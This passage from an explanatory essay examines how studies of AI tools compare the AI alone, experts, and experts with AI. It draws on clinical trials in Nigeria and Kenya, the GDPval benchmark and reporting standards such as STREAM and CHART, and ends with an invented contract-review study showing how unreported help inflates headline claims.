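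Which test matters more depends on the device's intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, who will use it and on which patients. The same software could offer radiologists a second opinion, move urgent scans to the front of the queue or clear scans as normal so that no one reads them. A test with radiologists is the most direct evidence for the second opinion. It would be misleading for clearing scans, because the radiologists in the study would catch tumours the software missed, and nobody would catch those in the clinic. Regulators want the test to match the intended use because they are approving the device for that use, and its benefits and harms depend on who acts on the output.

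### Who prepares the input

Imaging software receives the scan itself, but a chatbot that comments on a patient's care depends on what somebody wrote down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied this kind of assistance at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then received comments from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician separately examined and treated each patient. For 491 patients, the physician also judged the health worker's plans from before and after the comments, without knowing which was which.

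The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Someone who reads only the notes can judge whether a plan fits what is written there, but may not be able to tell that the health worker forgot to ask about something important.

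Poor notes explained only a little of the result. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its comments improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. A clinic that relies on such workers to filter out bad advice is therefore using a check that barely worked in this study. Patients in the study were better protected because a physician saw every one of them, but many rural clinics in Nigeria have no physician.

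### Coaching that came with the tool

Support staff can also make a tool look better than it will be without them. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Penda's tool, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record in the background as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge. The clinician still makes every decision. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

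In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and outside physicians rated a random sample of the records without knowing who had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than clinicians without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that chance could explain.

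Access to the tool came with a campaign to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians had some training but little follow-up, and many ignored the red warnings. Penda then had managers and respected colleagues coach them individually. It also told each clinician with the tool how often they left a red warning unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the comparison group, where the software ran silently, the share stayed at about 40%.

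| Reduction in errors | First month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Korom and colleagues take the larger effects in the main period as evidence that the coaching helped. They may be right, but Penda didn't randomise the coaching. During the first month, engineers also sped up the software and adjusted its warnings, which clinicians had not always been able to see. By March, the clinicians also had a month's practice. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so chance could account for some of the difference.

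The randomised comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and the rollout. Coaching might have improved care even without the warnings, because people who learn that they rank below their colleagues often become more careful. Penda could have tested this by giving the same feedback to half of the comparison group, since the silent software was already recording that group's unresolved warnings.

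CONSORT-EHEALTH distinguishes support for a trial from support in routine use, and a buyer likewise has to ask which of this will continue. A similar network that copies both the software and the coaching can use the 16% and 13% as estimates. A network that only installs the software has little evidence except the first month, when the software still had faults. Either would need more staff time, because the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

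Four days after that study ended, a second trial began in the same network with nearly the same tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers and added no incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI arm and 2.0% in the arm without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Reviewers again rated the notes higher in the AI arm. They judged 92% of a sample of red warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5%.

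This second result doesn't show what the tool achieves without coaching. It concerns patient outcomes, while the first study's main result concerns errors in records. Many of the same clinicians probably took part in both studies, so some in the new AI arm had recently been coached, and some in the new comparison arm had recently used the tool. The first study suggests that clinicians learn from the tool, because the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among its users. If that learning lasted, it would have made the two arms more alike.

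### Unpaid checking and claims about replacing workers

Penda's figures at least include the time clinicians spent on warnings, but claims about office work often leave out the person who checks the AI's output. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks with written instructions and reference files. Other professionals then compared unlabelled work from the models and a human expert. On 220 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time.

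Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) told readers that models could do the tasks "roughly a hundred times faster". For GPT-5 the figure was 90, but this compares the model's running time with the expert's working time and assumes that nobody reads the result. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. If the expert tries the model once and does the task personally whenever the result isn't good enough, the work gets faster by a factor of

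H ÷ (M + R + (1 − w)H)

where H is the expert's time for the task, M is the model's running time, R is the review time and w is the share of attempts that are good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the factor falls from 90 to 1.12. If the expert keeps retrying until the result is good enough, it is 1.39. GPT-4o would have slowed the expert down.

Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professionals on 84.9% of tasks. If ties count as good enough, and running the model and reviewing its output take as long as they did for GPT-5, the formula gives a speedup factor of about 2.3. Even a perfect model would reach only about 3.6, because review alone takes more than a quarter as long as the expert takes to do the task. The formula somewhat understates the AI's advantage, since it doesn't count the time people spend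 reviewing one another's work. But it also leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes, which graders found in roughly 3% of the cases where GPT-5 lost to the expert.

The experts' instructions are another human contribution. Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with prompts that were 42% as long on average and omitted details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context. A general prompt instructing GPT-5 to check its files and look for formatting errors raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

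*DAYJOB* (2026), Surge AI's own test of AI on tax work, includes an example of what a brief can leave out. A client asks whether to sell her former home in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI correctly replies that either date would preserve a valuable tax break, but doesn't mention that she will lose it if she sells after August 2027. A client who knew to ask about that deadline would need less help from an accountant.

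The GDPval scores support the claim that AI can often match a professional's work when it has a brief that a professional wrote. They don't show that a firm could dismiss the professional, who may also write the brief and check the result. They also don't show that jobs are safe. If AI cut expert hours by a factor of 2.3, a firm might need far fewer experts for the same amount of work.

Newer scores on these tasks often have no human comparator. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives a rating from GDPval-AA, another company's version of the test, instead of the comparison with professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with one another and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. On the usual scale for such ratings, it should win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model, but an employer can't tell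 from that how it compares with an accountant.

### Whether users will catch up

A vendor could reply that all these studies measure organisations that have only just started using AI. People will learn to write better prompts and engineers will build better scaffolds, so today's results from routine use will soon look too low. There is good evidence for this. Clinicians had to request advice from Penda's first version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's engineers then made it check every visit automatically, so clinicians didn't have to learn to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their time estimates are probably biased against the model, because professionals get better at correcting prompts and quicker at reviewing the work. The developers whom AI had slowed down in METR's first trial also appeared to be faster with it in the second.

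Organisations differ in their ability to learn. Penda had years of experience with electronic records and a team that could coach clinicians every week. Even there, the clinicians who ignored the most warnings had started to slip back by the end of the study. A member of the public asking a chatbot about a bad headache has no such team, though the developer could make up for some of this, for example by making the chatbot ask about missing symptoms. Researchers would then have to test the new version with real users.

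Practice also doesn't always make people better at using a model's advice. The health workers in Kano could hardly tell the model's helpful recommendations from the others. If experience only made them trust the model more, they would accept more of both kinds.

A hospital signing a five-year contract should care about what its staff could achieve after a year's practice, and a study of beginners may well understate that. The hospital needs a study that includes an arm of experienced users and counts the cost of training them. A forecast that staff will improve is a weaker reason to start using the system now, because the first patients will depend on the skills staff already have. Assuming that users will become skilled is cautious in a safety test, but in a clinic that assumption can lead staff to rely on a system they can't yet use well.

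## Writing down what each arm contains

A hospital can account for coaching or an unusually good prompt in a study only if the researchers reported it. Since 2025, researchers have written reporting standards for three kinds of AI study. STREAM covers tests in which a model works alone on chemical and biological questions. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, covers studies that score chatbots' health advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials in which people work with or without AI.

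### What the standards require for each arm

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM's 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of the criteria have a minimum and a full-credit version. For elicitation, the minimum is to list how testers prompted the model, whether they generated several answers and picked one, and which tools and scaffold the model had. For full credit, developers also explain how they designed the prompts, give examples if they can, and state the limits on computing. Other criteria cover which version of the model the testers used, whether the public gets the same version, and which safeguards were active.

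Each criterion in STREAM comes with a sample answer about an imaginary system. In the answer on elicitation, six researchers work for eight weeks and outside specialists add 120 hours. The criterion mentions computing limits but not staff time, so a developer could earn full credit without reporting any hours. The imaginary testers also generate five answers to each question and keep the one that scores highest. Ordinary users couldn't do this, but the reporting is still good because readers can see how the testers got the score. STREAM grades only the report, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report reveals its faults.

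CHART is more thorough about prompts. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists its 12 items, which were developed through a survey of 531 people and meetings of a 48-member panel. Under item 5, researchers provide their prompts and describe where the prompts came from, how they changed, and the number and backgrounds of the people who worked on them. Under item 6, researchers give the dates of their queries, say whether each prompt had its own chat session, and provide every response, which makes it harder to run a question five times and report only the best answer.

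Item 5 can be brief. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* explains in one paragraph that the researchers reused one prompt from an earlier study and wrote two new ones, which they tested and revised. It also gives the researchers' training, which included medicine and information science.

STREAM's minimum requirements for the expert arm include reporting how much time the experts had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also report how they motivated the experts and how long a typical question took. All of this must appear in the developer's own report, even if another organisation tested the experts.

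*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* illustrates why. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores, so the paper added some from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. But on a virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while the model only had to pick one. A reader who compared the two scores without knowing this would overrate the model.

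STREAM doesn't cover uplift studies and CHART doesn't cover randomised trials, so researchers need the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* for the human-plus-AI arm. Under guideline 25, the arms should differ only in access to AI. Researchers should justify what the control group gets and avoid combining AI with extra training or a better interface. Avoiding these additions suits an explanatory aim better than a pragmatic one. Under guideline 14, the control group should have the same screen with the AI features switched off. Under guideline 13, researchers should use activity logs or screen recordings to find out who actually used AI.

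The guidelines also include a template for claims, which covers the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparator, the study period and, finally, where the result may not apply. Reviewers can treat a claim that doesn't fit the template as a likely overstatement. But the template begins with people assigned to AI access, so it can't be used for claims about AI working alone.

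All three standards call for the model's version and some account of the prompts, but none was written for a study with all three arms. None specifically requires researchers to report the hours people spent preparing each arm, or to include a log of the hints and corrections that staff gave the AI, like the interaction cards some mathematicians use. The standards also don't require researchers to mark which inputs later users would have, although STREAM's question about whether the public gets the same model partly covers this.

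### Whether researchers follow them

There is little direct evidence yet. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini. All three came out before the standard, so the results show what reporting was like without it. None described elicitation in full. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

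Reporting in medicine was also poor before CHART. Huo and colleagues found 137 studies of chatbot health advice, few of which explained how the researchers had developed their prompts. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 27.6% reported the exact model version, 22.8% the number of attempts and 41.1% the full prompts.

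Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after July 2024, when another checklist for medical studies of language models, TRIPOD-LLM, appeared. The share of studies with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. The checklist is unlikely to have caused the drop, and researchers had probably finished many of the later papers before they could have read it. The comparison suggests that publishing a checklist doesn't improve reporting within a few months.

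Smaller reviews differ widely in how fully their studies reported prompts. None of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* gave its prompts in full. In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, 23 of 31 studies gave enough detail about prompts for others to repeat the work, but only three fully reported the model's settings.

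Six journals published CHART simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues such guidelines. Some researchers have begun to use CHART. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* and *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* both include completed checklists. For *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, researchers followed CHART in planning their records of versions, dates and prompts in advance. These examples show that researchers can follow CHART, but not how many do or how accurately they fill in the checklist.

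Outside medicine, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of cases. When a developer and an outside group had both reported results for the same test, the outside groups gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave almost none.

### An invented study, arm by arm

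In this invented example, a vendor sells a product that checks contracts against a client's playbook. Researchers test it on 60 supply contracts with a 20-item playbook, which makes 1,200 verdicts of "met" or "not met". Each contract gets three reviews: one by the product, one by a lawyer without AI, and one by another lawyer who has the product. The researchers randomly assign 24 experienced lawyers to the two human arms, 12 to each, and every lawyer reviews five contracts. The vendor then announces that "AI outperforms lawyers at contract review".

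The table uses the numbering of TIDieR, the medical checklist for describing treatments. It omits the items on name, rationale, mode of delivery and location.

| Input (TIDieR item) | AI-alone arm | Expert arm | Human-plus-AI arm | In routine use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings (3) | The supplier's 2 March version, default settings | No AI | Same as AI-alone arm | Yes, until the supplier updates it |
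| Prompts and who wrote them (3, 5) | Four pages by the vendor's engineer and lawyer | No prompt; playbook and a page about the client | Vendor's prompt, plus the lawyers' own questions | Yes |
| Preparation (4) | 40 hours, using 30 older contracts from the same client | One hour with the playbook | Vendor's 40 hours, plus one hour with the playbook | Only if the vendor does the same for each client |
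| Tools (3) | Search of statutes | Word processor, legal database, old contracts; no colleagues | Expert arm's tools, plus the product | Yes, and lawyers could also ask colleagues |
| Attempts and selection (8) | Three reviews per contract; the vendor's lawyer submits the best | One review | The product shows one review; the lawyer writes the final one | No vendor's lawyer |
| Time per contract (8) | 6 minutes for the product, 15 for the vendor's lawyer | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 60 minutes | No fixed limit for lawyers |
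| Permitted help (9) | Restarts after crashes | Answers about the instructions | Answers about the instructions, technical support | Restarts and technical support only |
| Log of help given (10, 12) | 5 restarts, 12 hints to reread a clause | 3 answers | 4 answers, 9 support calls | No hints |
| User training (4) | None | Three hours on the legal database | Three hours on the product, using tenancy agreements | A one-hour video for customers |
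| Planned delivery (11) | No hints | No AI | Product open for all 60 reviews | Each firm decides |
| Actual delivery (12) | Hints on 12 contracts | No AI in the screen recordings | Product open for 51 reviews | Unknown; nobody will be watching |

### From the headline to a supported claim

In the reviews that the vendor's lawyer submitted, 84% of the verdicts were correct. Lawyers without AI averaged 78%, so the announcement has some basis. But the researchers saved every draft, so they can also score the product without some of the help it received.

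| What the researchers score | Correct verdicts | Difference from lawyers without AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The product's first review | 76% | −2 points (−6 to 2) |
| The best of three, before any hints | 82% | +4 points (0 to 8) |
| The submitted review, after hints | 84% | +6 points (2 to 10) |

The 84% includes the effect of hints that the plan didn't allow. The 82% was measured according to the plan, but the plan included a lawyer whom no customer will have. A firm that buys the product should therefore look at the 76%, unless its own lawyer will choose among three reviews. Even the 76% depends on the vendor's 40 hours of work with this client's older contracts.

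An accurate headline could still be short, such as "AI beats lawyers at contract checks when another lawyer picks its answers". The claim beneath it might read, "On 60 supply contracts from one client, a product tuned on that client's older contracts got 76% of playbook checks right on its first review. It reached 84% when the vendor's lawyer chose among three reviews and gave hints. Twelve experienced lawyers without AI or colleagues averaged 78%."

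Lawyers with the product averaged 82% accuracy. In the 2026 template, the claim would read, "Among experienced lawyers checking supply contracts for one client, assignment to the product and three hours' training in it changed accuracy by an estimated 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1 to 9), compared with a legal database and three hours' training in it, over five contracts each. Other clients, other kinds of contract and later versions of the product need further tests." The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the product improves lawyers' accuracy.

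The row on attempts and selection also affects the comparison between the AI alone and lawyers with AI. These lawyers saw only one AI review per contract, without the vendor's choice or hints, so the comparable score for the AI alone is 76%. The lawyers scored 82%, an improvement of 6 points. Using the AI's 84% score instead would suggest that they made its work slightly worse.

### Secrecy, hazards and cost

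The vendor may refuse to publish its prompt because competitors could copy it, but most of the table doesn't require the prompt's text. The vendor can still reveal that two people spent 40 hours on the four-page prompt and that a lawyer chose among the reviews. It can also show the full prompt and the logs to an independent reviewer, who confirms publicly that the description is accurate.

The standards differ on this arrangement. Under STREAM, a developer can get credit for withheld details if an independent party has seen and vouches for them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has four levels: disclosing what researchers did, sharing the materials, having an outsider verify both, and testing whether the findings hold up when others repeat the work. Researchers should make stronger claims only as they move up the levels. Verification builds on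 sharing, so on a strict reading a study with a secret prompt stays at the lowest level even if an auditor has checked everything. That seems too harsh on the vendor, but it reflects how much outsiders still can't check for themselves.

Independent verification has limits too. A reviewer can compare the prompt with its description but can't detect a hint someone gave by phone and never logged. A reviewer the vendor chooses and pays may also be lenient. Customers still can't read the prompt to judge whether it suits their contracts, although they would probably learn more by trying the product on those contracts.

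When a study tests dangerous capabilities, details of what each arm contains could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers remove sensitive material from the public report, give it to a body such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Developers can often publish an example question with the pathogen's name blacked out. Knowing the number of attempts, or whether an expert helped the participants, will seldom help an attacker.

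Elicitation is harder to handle this way. Outsiders need the details to judge a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, but an attacker could copy the same details. If the institute says only that its testers tried hard enough, readers have to trust its judgement instead of examining the evidence. Developers may also withhold elicitation methods because the methods are commercially valuable, and the public can't easily tell whether a developer that cites safety is also protecting a trade secret.

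Full reporting also takes time from teams that are often in a hurry to release a model. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found that many criteria need only a few sentences. The 2026 guidelines are much more demanding. For new claims about AI's effects, they replace the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with 0.005. A simple two-arm trial needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect at that threshold. The guidelines' developers acknowledge that some teams will struggle, and that following only some of the guidelines is difficult because they depend on one another. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

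A team that can't afford a larger trial can still describe its arms. This takes little effort if staff write down each restart or hint when it happens, but reconstructing the record months later may be impossible.

Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have been slow to fill in documentation forms, so they built software that collects information from existing public records. It can find model settings and details of a test, but they deliberately left pilot runs and changes during a run to other records, such as plans that researchers register in advance. In the invented study, such software could fill in much of the row on model version and settings, but it could report the 12 hints only if the vendor's lawyer had written them down.
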